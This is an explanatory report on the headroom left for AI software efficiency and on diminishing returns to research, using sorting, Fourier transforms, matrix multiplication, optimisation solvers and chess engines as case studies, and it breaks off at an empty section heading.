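# How much more efficient AI software can become, and how returns to research fall near the limits

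## What efficiency, headroom and returns to research mean

The efficiency of AI software is how much an AI system achieves per unit of computation. It has risen quickly since about 2012, as better algorithms and data have let developers train and run systems of a given ability with less computation. It cannot rise forever, because any given task needs some computation and any given machine has some best program. The distance to those limits matters most for forecasts of what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves. Better software would then supply more research labour, which would produce still better software, and AI could advance without any more chips. Forecasters call this a software-only feedback loop.

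In this literature, software means everything that improves AI other than more or better hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) count the structure of a model, the algorithm that trains it and the techniques for obtaining good training data. They also count ways of using a finished model, such as prompts and the surrounding programs ("scaffolding") that let it browse the web or work alongside copies of itself.

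### Efficiency and effective compute

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the largest training runs now probably take more than 10²⁶ of them. Quantities this large are easier to discuss in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. An OOM is a factor of ten, so three OOMs are a factor of 1,000.

Training efficiency is how little computation developers need to train a model to a given level of capability. Inference efficiency is how little they need to run a model of that capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that can pass a certain exam, and that a year later better methods produce an equally good model with 10²³. Training efficiency has gone up by one OOM. If the developer uses the full 10²⁴ FLOP with the new methods, the result is a better model,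 roughly as good as one the old methods would have produced with 10²⁵. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, which in this example is 10²⁵ FLOP relative to the old methods. Because the two factors multiply, effective compute can grow much faster than either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. If software efficiency also rose sixfold a year, effective compute would grow about thirtyfold a year.

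Training and inference efficiency tend to rise together, but not always by the same amount. Eth and Davidson consider a method that makes a model ten times smaller with no loss of ability. Running the model then takes a tenth as much compute. Training it takes about a hundredth as much, because a model ten times smaller also needs only about a tenth of the data, according to a rule for sizing training runs that DeepMind published in 2022. Other methods, such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, mostly make models more efficient to run.

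"A given level of capability" can be measured in several ways. One is pretraining loss, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as a measure of how well a raw language model compresses text. Pretraining loss would not reflect even a large advance in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code or solve science problems. Benchmark scores do reflect such advances, but developers can train models specifically to score well on a benchmark. Some improvements also give a model abilities that no earlier model had at any price, so there is no earlier cost to compare with. Eth and Davidson count such an improvement as a doubling of software if it raises the total intellectual output of AI systems as much as running twice as many copies would.

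Estimates of the current pace agree that efficiency improves several-fold a year, but differ widely on the rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year, with results from 1 to 50 times depending on the family of models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times by following only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude (OOM), with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

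### Floors and ceilings

Headroom is the distance, in OOMs, between present software and a limit. The limit can be a floor, which is the least computation with which any software could do a fixed task, or a ceiling, which is the highest capability that any software could get from a fixed amount of computation. The floor matters to someone who wants to run today's chatbot on a phone, while the ceiling matters to someone who wants the most capable system their data centre can support.

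The headroom down to the floor can differ from the headroom up to the ceiling, because a software improvement may save a different factor at different scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They write f(C) for the factor by which a new algorithm cuts the computation needed to match an old one that uses an amount C. If the new algorithm is perfect software, the headroom down to the floor is f(C) for a model that uses C today. The headroom up to the ceiling is f evaluated at a much larger amount, which is the computation today's software would need to match the best system that perfect software could train on the present computing budget.

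A hypothetical example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the present budget is 10²² FLOP and perfect software could match today's model with 10¹⁸, so the floor is four OOMs down. Suppose also that the saving grows by one OOM for every three OOMs of computation added to today's software. Today's software would then need 10²⁸ FLOP to match what perfect software does with 10²², so the ceiling is six OOMs up. If today's methods level off before they reach that capability, no amount of computation would let them match it. The ceiling would then be infinitely far up, while the floor would still be four OOMs down.

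Real savings in computation vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models using the LSTM design, which was standard until about 2017, and the Transformer design, which has since replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a lenient error threshold, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Such an improvement raises the ceiling by more than a test on an easy task would suggest.

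Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, has the opposite profile. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger teacher and took 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a gain of about 1.5 OOMs towards the floor. It is no gain towards the ceiling, since distillation makes an existing capability cheaper and does not let the same budget buy a higher one. (The 3% also leaves out what the teacher cost to train.)

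Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that much of the research on model designs kept very large training runs from breaking down. Such research may save hardly any computation on a small task, but without it a large budget would be partly wasted. Measurements of efficiency at small scale can therefore miss its benefit almost completely.

### What kind of limit

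Claims about floors and ceilings rest on different kinds of evidence, the strongest of which is a proven mathematical bound. For example, any method that finds the largest of a million unsorted numbers by comparing them in pairs needs at least 999,999 comparisons, because every number except the largest must turn out smaller in at least one comparison. Going through the list while keeping track of the largest number so far takes exactly that many, so this task has no headroom. Few tasks have a known method that matches the proven bound. Often the best proven bound is far below what the best known method needs, and the true floor could be anywhere between them.

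A physical bound follows from the laws of nature and the hardware in use. Signals cross a chip at a finite speed, and Eth and Davidson point out that software cannot improve faster than the hardware can put the improvements into effect. They also observe that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of distinct algorithms. One of these must be the best, or tie for best, so a ceiling exists. We can infer almost nothing from this about how high the ceiling is, because the number of possible programs is so large that present software could be close to the best of them or extremely far from it.

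Today's methods, data and hardware also impose practical limits. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists several. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support the current pace of progress past 2028. Experiments use up computing power, and a training run can take three months or more. A change of method can overcome even severe limits of this kind. In mathematics and coding, developers have already partly overcome the shortage of human data by having models generate attempts and learn from the successful ones. Practical limits are therefore good evidence about the next few years but not about the total headroom.

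### Returns to research

Headroom is how much more efficient software can become. How fast research can achieve those gains depends on the returns to software research, written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research ever done in the field. Doubling it makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

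People currently supply most of that effort. Once AI research is fully automated, meaning AI systems can do all the work of human AI researchers, the software itself would supply it. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware runs two researchers, then four, and so on. Each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the one before, because researchers find the easier ideas first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many more papers each doubling takes.

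| Papers needed for successive doublings | Corresponding r | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 0.63 | 2, 3, 4.5 | The loop slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 2, 2, 2 | The loop holds steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1.7 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | The loop speeds up |

The workforce doubles each round, so the pace stays constant only if the work required also doubles, which is what r = 1 means. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. All three rows have diminishing returns, but above r = 1 they are too weak to offset the growing workforce.

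Software can improve quickly for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. If r is 3 instead, the next four take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r stayed at 3, the intervals would shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months, which cannot happen.

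The toy model also assumes that twice the software means twice the research. This assumption is safest for inference efficiency, where the same hardware can run twice as many researchers. Training efficiency gives better researchers rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues, who make the same assumption there, call it potentially questionable. Large teams also duplicate work. Eth and Davidson note that allowing for this would bring both the fast and the slow courses closer to the steady one, without changing the threshold.

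It is uncertain whether r is above 1 today. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% interval extends below 1 in two of the three. The historical data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, whereas the loop would have to run on roughly constant hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the resulting bias with made-up figures. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company records an efficiency gain of about threefold. If it had tried the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have found a 2.5-fold gain. A forecast for fixed hardware should use this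 smaller figure.

Davidson expects the correction to be small because he guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, over modest increases in scale. Ho takes the dependence on growing compute more seriously and, largely for that reason, now thinks a runaway loop is less likely than he used to. They disagree about how much of the measured progress came from running a few good designs at ever larger scale, and the companies have not published the comparisons that would settle the question.

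### Why r must fall to zero

At a ceiling, more research effort produces no improvement, so doubling it yields zero doublings of software and r is zero by definition. If r is above 1 when the loop begins, it must pass through 1 on its way down, and from that point the loop slows even though software is still improving. Eth and Davidson accept this, as do Chan and colleagues. None of them claims to know how early r begins to fall, though researchers have since written equations for its decline.

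The ceiling therefore caps the number of doublings the loop can achieve. If it lies three OOMs above the software that first automates AI research, there is room for about ten doublings. Ten OOMs would leave room for about 33. A high r at the start speeds up the early doublings but does not add to the total. Which limit applies depends on what the loop can improve. If it only reduced the compute needed to run researchers of fixed ability, as in the toy model, it would end at the floor for inference. Once it can also make them more able, the limit is the ceiling on everything the hardware could do.

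Published estimates of the total headroom are rough. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the ceiling to be only slightly above the first systems that automate AI research. They argue that humans are presumably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. That is a fair reason to doubt that human-level research ability is the best a data centre can do, but it does not establish how many orders of magnitude of headroom there are.

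## Sorting, Fourier transforms and matrix multiplication

Nobody can calculate the least computation that would train a given AI system. Mathematicians know much more about the minimum for some older problems that have exact definitions. Three of the most thoroughly studied are sorting a list, splitting a signal into its frequencies and multiplying two tables of numbers. The last makes up most of the arithmetic in a modern neural network, so a faster method that worked for tables of ordinary size would reduce the computation needed to train and run nearly every AI system.

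### Sorting

A program that sorts n different items using only comparisons between pairs needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The items could start in any of n! orders, and the program must tell them all apart because each needs a different rearrangement. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders, and 2^k must therefore be at least n!. Three items, for example, have six possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so at least one order takes a third comparison.

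For one million items, the bound is about 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges them by repeatedly comparing the two front items and taking the smaller. In the worst case, it takes 18.95 million comparisons for a million items, 2.5% more than the bound. The obvious method, comparing every item with every other, takes about 500 billion. Merge sort thus gains 4.4 OOMs over the obvious method at this size, and no later method can gain more than about 0.01 OOM over merge sort.

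The bound applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. If the items are whole numbers from a limited range, a program can count how often each number occurs and write out the sorted list from the counts. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives about 4n steps for this method, called counting sort, or four million steps for a million items. A step is not the same as a comparison, but the total grows in proportion to n, which no comparison method can achieve. Counting sort is not subject to the bound because it uses extra information about the items. Every proven lower bound applies to a particular task and a particular set of permitted operations, and some of the largest gains come from changing one or the other.

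### Fourier transforms

The discrete Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and measures how strongly each of n frequencies is present. Each frequency is a weighted sum of all n samples, so the direct calculation takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log₂ n. It transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered samples separately, then combines the results. Each half is split in the same way until only single samples remain, which takes log₂ n rounds of about n operations each. For a million samples, the count falls from 10¹² to about 2 × 10⁷, a gain of 4.7 OOMs.

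For the next six decades, nobody found a method that beat the FFT by more than a constant factor or proved that none existed. Jacques Morgenstern showed in 1973 that n log n operations are necessary if no constant in the calculation is larger than one, but a faster method might use larger constants. Without such a restriction, the best proven lower bound was proportional to n.

An unreleased OpenAI model settled the question in the autumn of 2026. The first result, in October, was a method that takes slightly fewer than n log n operations. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, wrote that the FFT had been beaten only "in some VERY theoretical sense". Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, give a version whose operation count grows as n(log n)^0.997. For a million samples, that would save less than 1% of the operations, even if the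 new method had no overhead.

On 24 November OpenAI followed this with a proof that the number of operations needed grows as n√(log n), give or take very small powers of the logarithm. The proof shows that a method this fast exists and that no method can be faster. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result applies to circuits in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two values. For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so Maier estimates that a perfect method could save at most a factor of four or five, or roughly 0.65 OOM.

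That figure assumes that the constants in front of the two formulas are about equal, but OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constant for the new method. A cruder limit, which needs no constants, is that nothing could beat the FFT by more than about twentyfold (1.3 OOMs) at this size, because producing n outputs takes at least n operations. Neither figure translates directly into running time, because real FFT programs spend most of their time moving data, which the theorem does not count.

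### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns computes each entry of the answer from one row and one column, using n multiplications. The answer has n² entries, so the total is n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that methods can achieve or get arbitrarily close to. It cannot be below 2, because any method has to produce n² numbers.

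Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is below 3. If each matrix is split into four square blocks, the schoolbook method multiplies eight pairs of blocks. Strassen found a way to add and subtract blocks beforehand so that seven multiplications are enough. Each of those seven is itself a matrix multiplication, so the same method can be applied to it. After k levels the program does 7^k small multiplications instead of 8^k, which gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

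| Date | Method | Exponent | Nominal saving over schoolbook at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | Schoolbook | 3 | 1× |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 6× |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 315× |
| August 2026 | Refined laser method | 2.371177 | 328× |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, from polynomial identities | 2.258 | 929× |
| October 2026 | OpenAI, improved | 2.25 | 1,000× |

The savings in the last column are n³ divided by n to the given exponent. They leave out constant factors, which are large enough to make every method below Strassen's impractical.

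Between 1990 and the summer of 2026, researchers mostly refined one technique, the laser method. Li (2026) notes in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* that all this work changed only the third decimal place of Coppersmith and Winograd's figure. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) had already described one new record as the limit of the approach. AI at first brought only another small improvement. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, to improve the optimization at the heart of the laser method, which lowered the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

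OpenAI's model took a different approach, starting from ways to multiply many polynomials at once. It reached an exponent of 2.258 in September and 9/4, or 2.25, in October. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof, also checked in Lean, that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof is by contradiction. Anyone with a better algorithm could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network, one that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds of shrinking would take the network below the minimum size established by a separate theorem.

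Most specialists guessed the lower limit on the exponent wrongly. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls often hearing colleagues express extreme confidence that it was 2. At n = 10,000, an exponent of 2 would have meant nominal headroom of another order of magnitude beyond today's best exponent, but there turns out to be none.

### Algorithms that are fast only in theory

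An exponent describes how the number of operations grows as the matrices get larger, but it leaves out the constant in front. Suppose a method takes a billion times n^2.25 operations (the billion is invented). It beats the schoolbook method only when n^0.75 exceeds a billion, which means n must exceed 10¹². A matrix of that size has 10²⁴ entries, far more than all the world's storage could hold. Computer scientists call algorithms that are faster only at such impractical sizes "galactic".

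OpenAI's October proof established that an algorithm must exist without giving one, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that it provides "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then constructed an explicit algorithm, and its design shows where the huge constants come from. The basic step computes c + 2 products of polynomials using c multiplications, where c is a number the designer chooses. The best exponent the method can approach is 3 (no improvement) for c = 2, about 2.37 for c = 10, and about 2.26 for c = 100. To approach these values, the designer has to apply the step in many variables at once, and the number of products in a single round is c raised to the number of variables. With c = 10 and eight variables, that is 100 million. The matrices must be large enough to supply blocks for all these products, and to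 do so again at each further level of recursion. Pass describes the algorithm as still galactic.

OpenAI's model also found a method for multiplying very large whole numbers that takes fewer than n log n steps. According to *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026), which works through the algorithm, its central step saves a little work on each transform, but only if the transforms have many dimensions and a program runs an enormous batch of them together. Most, though not all, of the new algorithms that AI has found this year are impractical for similar reasons.

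At practical sizes the floor is much less certain than the exponent. OpenAI's November paper includes a bound for matrices of every size, although the computer-checked part of the proof does not cover it. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports it as at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000 this is 500 million, while Strassen's method, applied recursively all the way down, would need about 170 billion. The remaining headroom in multiplications is therefore between zero and 2.5 OOMs, and no known theorem narrows that range. The new theorem settled a question more than fifty years old, but it has hardly raised the proven floor for matrices that people actually multiply, because an older bound by Markus Bläser, about 2.5n², already gives 250 million for n = 10,000 and is the stronger of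 the two for matrices with fewer than 625 rows.

Researchers who want usable savings look for better ways to multiply small matrices, since a program can apply a small scheme to the blocks of a larger matrix, as Strassen did. Two levels of Strassen's trick multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and AI systems have since found schemes that use fewer. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treats the search as a single-player game, found a scheme with 47 for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found one with 48 for complex numbers. These schemes use 4% and 2% fewer multiplications each time a program applies them, though any extra additions would reduce the saving. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that even 3-by-3 matrices had not been fully solved.

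### A survey of 113 problems

Three famous problems might not be typical. To get a broader sample, Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks, chosen to cover 11 areas of computer science in each decade since the 1960s. They included every problem the textbooks treated as important, if at least one research paper addressed it and its solution was exact rather than approximate. This gave 113 "algorithm families", each containing the methods for solving one problem. They then searched more than 1,137 papers for every reduction in how fast the worst-case amount of computation grows with the size of the problem.

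Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14% had improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year. In most of that 14%, the first method took exponential time, meaning that each additional item multiplied the work, and a later method's running time grew far more slowly. One example is arranging records in a tree so that look-ups are as quick as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced the time to the order of n³, where n is the number of records, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to n log n, where it has stayed.

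The size of the gains depends heavily on the size of the problem. For searching a set of points for the one nearest to a given point, the total improvement is 15-fold with a hundred points and about four million-fold with a hundred million. The same pattern holds across the sample:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
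| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Galactic algorithms could have inflated these figures, because Sherry and Thompson ignored constant factors. To check, they reconstructed the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithm in 65% of the families, and found almost the same gains. Matrix multiplication therefore seems to be an exception. They acknowledge a gap in this check, because the most complicated algorithms are the most likely to have large constants and their steps are the hardest to count. Ignoring constant factors can also understate progress. A new method that cuts the work tenfold at every problem size does not change the growth rate, so they counted it as no improvement.

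Hardware improved fairly smoothly over these decades, while algorithms improved in rare, large jumps. The maximum subarray problem, which asks for the stretch of a list with the largest sum, went from needing n³ operations to n², then n log n, and in 1982 n. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, these steps reduced the number of operations by 6, 4.7 and 1.3 OOMs. That is a trillion-fold gain in about five years, compared with roughly 30,000-fold from three decades of better hardware (Computing Community Consortium, 2024). Progress then stopped, because any method has to read every number at least once. The overall efficiency of AI software could look smooth even if its parts improve in jumps, since an AI system combines many algorithms that may not all improve at the same time.

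Progress slows before reaching a floor in some cases but not in others. Sorting came close to its floor in one step, while the maximum subarray problem took three steps, each smaller than the last. Across the whole survey, 34% of the known algorithm families improved during the 1970s, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that it may have fallen because some algorithms were already optimal, the easy ideas had run out, or researchers had turned to approximate methods, but their data cannot separate these causes.

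Matrix multiplication shows that returns to research can fall almost to zero while a large gain is still available. Between 1990 and August 2026, the nominal saving at n = 10,000 grew by 4%, or 0.06 of a doubling. If total research effort on the problem doubled over those 36 years, r was about 0.06. By early October, a different approach had tripled the saving, or 1.6 doublings. The effort this took is unknown, so we can't calculate a comparable r. Anyone who estimated the floor on the exponent from the record up to August would have put it near 2.37 and missed half an OOM of headroom at that size, though none of that headroom has any practical use yet.

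## Optimisation solvers and chess engines

Optimisation solvers and chess engines have improved by several orders of magnitude on problems that people want to solve, and researchers have measured the progress for decades. Theory gives a minimum number of comparisons for sorting, but nobody can calculate the least computation needed to plan a particular airline's timetable or find the best move in a particular chess position. The past record is therefore the main evidence about how returns to research change as these fields mature.

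### What solvers do

In a linear program, the aim is to find the quantities that give the lowest cost or the highest profit, when the cost or profit and all the restrictions are expressed as weighted sums of those quantities. An early example was the economist George Stigler's diet problem, which was to find the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of each nutrient. Bixby (2012) recounts in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that solving a version with 77 foods took 120 person-days of calculation.

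The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, is still a standard method. The permitted solutions form a many-sided solid, and one of its corners is always a best solution. The algorithm moves from each corner to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. Barrier methods, which researchers developed after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, move through the inside of the solid instead.

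In a mixed-integer linear program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, because a company cannot open 0.4 of a warehouse. The solver first ignores this requirement and solves the easier linear program. If the answer includes 0.4 of a warehouse, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with the warehouse closed and one with it open, and treats each in the same way. No solution in a branch can cost less than the answer to that branch's linear program, so the solver can discard any branch that cannot beat a solution it has already found. In the worst case the number of branches grows exponentially. Modern solvers avoid most of them by simplifying the problem in advance, finding good solutions early and adding "cutting planes", which are extra restrictions that exclude some fractional answers but no whole-number ones.

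A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and tries to find values that make it true, or to prove that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs by giving them a formula that can be true only if the design has a fault.

### Speedups on equal hardware

To separate software gains from hardware gains, researchers run old and new solvers on the same computer. Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, did this for successive versions of CPLEX. Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made its linear programming about 3,300 times faster, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. With both gains, a problem that took two months to solve in 1988 would have taken about a second in 2004.

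Bixby recalls a general feeling among specialists in the mid-1980s that the simplex algorithm, then nearly 40 years old, would not get much better. Karmarkar's paper then drew people back to the subject, which led to practical barrier methods and a far faster simplex algorithm. By 2012 practitioners commonly regarded linear programming as a solved problem, and Bixby reported essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms since 2004. Gurobi repeated that assessment in slides from 2017.

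Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured more recent gains in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They first ran the same software on an old Pentium III and on a modern processor, which was about 20 times faster. They then used the modern machine to compare, for each problem, the fastest of several solvers from around 2001 with the fastest of several from around 2020. They averaged the speedups over the problems that both generations could solve within a day.

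| Type of problem | Period | Gain from software | Average gain per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1988–2004 | 3,300× | 66% | Bixby |
| Linear | 2001–2020 | 9× | 12% | Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer | 1991–2007 | 29,000× | 90% | Bixby |
| Mixed-integer | 2009–2012 | 16× | about 150% | Bixby |
| Mixed-integer | 2001–2020 | 50× | 22% | Koch and colleagues |

The ninefold gain for linear programs is compatible with Bixby's report of a standstill, because part of the gain came before 2004. The new solvers could also use up to eight processor cores, while most of the old ones could use only one, so some of the gain comes from making better use of newer hardware. Koch and colleagues add that a given algorithm in a given solver often did not get faster at all, even though the fastest choice available in 2020 was faster than the fastest in 2001.

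The mixed-integer figures differ largely because of how the researchers counted. Bixby measured the gain from each version of CPLEX to the next and multiplied the results. Andrea Lodi, whose study Koch and colleagues summarise, compared the first and last of those versions directly and found a gain of only 68-fold, less than a four-hundredth of Bixby's. Both studies gave the solvers 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, for each problem. In that time the 1991 version could solve 15% of Lodi's problems, and the 2007 version 67%. A problem that would have taken the old version a year can count for at most eight hours in a direct comparison, which hides most of the improvement. Bixby's chain preserves more of it, because each link includes problems that the newer version has only just become able to solve, and these tend to speed up the most. The product, though, combines gains on different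 sets of problems and need not describe any one of them. (A still larger estimate, which *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites, is 780,000-fold from 1991 to 2015.)

Any single speedup figure is arbitrary if it includes problems that old solvers could not finish. In MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, Koch and colleagues found 149 that no old solver could finish within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average on these problems. The measured speedup depends on the time limit and on how unfinished runs are counted. If runs are stopped after an hour and unfinished ones are counted as an hour, the average speedup over the collection is 37-fold. With a limit of 24 hours it is 335-fold, and if each unfinished run also carries a hundredfold penalty, it is 8,125-fold. Koch and colleagues therefore left the 149 problems out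 of their fiftyfold figure and reported separately how many there were.

Most of the apparent slowdown in mixed-integer programming disappears when gains are counted in the same way. Lodi's 68-fold gain over 16 years is 30% a year, measured with an eight-hour limit. Over the two decades to 2020, the gain was 20% a year with a one-hour limit and 34% with a 24-hour limit. The test problems differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no clear decline. Linear programming did slow down, according to Bixby.

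Progress on any one problem eventually runs out. Koch and colleagues find that better algorithms typically make a problem solvable first, then algorithms and hardware both speed it up, and once it is easy only hardware helps. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) gives an extreme example from SAT solvers. A 1994 solver needed 311 seconds for one benchmark problem, a 1996 solver needed 0.02 seconds, and later solvers made no useful difference. In SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, problems that at first took less than a second became 9% quicker to solve each year, while those that took more than 100 seconds became 24% quicker. The field keeps up its pace by moving on to harder problems, so a forecaster who tracks a fixed task will see returns disappear long before research stops producing better solvers.

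Koch and colleagues still expect diminishing returns. In their experience, each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than the last. They also found that only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours to solve, so a machine twelve times faster would have solved very few more within a two-hour limit. Yet every new release contained significant improvements, and five problems from a 2003 collection remained unsolved. At that time, no leading solver used graphics processors, the chips on which AI mostly runs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers now use them increasingly well for linear programs and that progress continues.

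*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a more direct comparison of software and hardware for SAT, by Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so twenty years of progress in algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of progress in hardware.

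### Chess engines

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and uses an evaluation function to estimate who is winning in the positions it reaches. Elo ratings measure how well engines play. If one engine is rated d points above another, its expected score per game is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

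Grace collected records for SAT solving, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. In these areas, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and perhaps half of that came from hardware. Grace warns that the sample probably leans towards fast progress, because people tend to publish figures for algorithms that have done well. The physics simulations, for example, came from reports that chose them to show how much software had improved.

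Later tests ran old and new engines on equal hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 2021 post by hippke on the forum LessWrong, compared two versions of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. That is a gain of 1.5 OOMs in eight years, or 54% a year. A good home computer became about eight times faster over the same period, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the ratio could differ in slower games.

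Until 2020, programmers wrote Stockfish's function for evaluating positions by hand, with rules about such things as pawn structure and king safety. On 6 August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a small neural network, which learns to evaluate positions from examples. An engine evaluates millions of positions, so a large network would slow it down too much. This one is "efficiently updatable", meaning that after each move it recalculates only what the move has changed. The Chess Programming Wiki records a sharp rise in test results after the network was added. According to Lichess, the developers removed the handwritten function altogether in version 16.1, released in 2024.

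The hobbyist Computer Chess Index (2026) tests successive versions on one ordinary processor, at three speeds of play. The table lists the time each side has for the whole game, excluding a small addition for every move.

| Stockfish versions | Period | Elo gain, 8 seconds | Elo gain, 60 seconds | Elo gain, 144 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | Nov 2016 – Jan 2020 | 126 | 104 | 131 |
| 11 to 12 (neural evaluation) | Jan – Sept 2020 | 168 | 105 | 90 |
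| 12 to 15 | Sept 2020 – Apr 2022 | 135 | 117 | 69 |
| 15 to 18 | Apr 2022 – Jan 2026 | 92 | 22 | 66 |

Neural evaluation brought as much improvement in eight months as earlier methods had in roughly two to four years, depending on the speed of play. The network for Stockfish 18 learned from more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a larger neural engine. Testing how strongly the finished program plays on a given processor leaves out the computation used to evaluate those positions and train the network. The gain is real for anyone who runs the engine, but it overstates how much human ingenuity alone achieved.

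### Gains depend on the hardware

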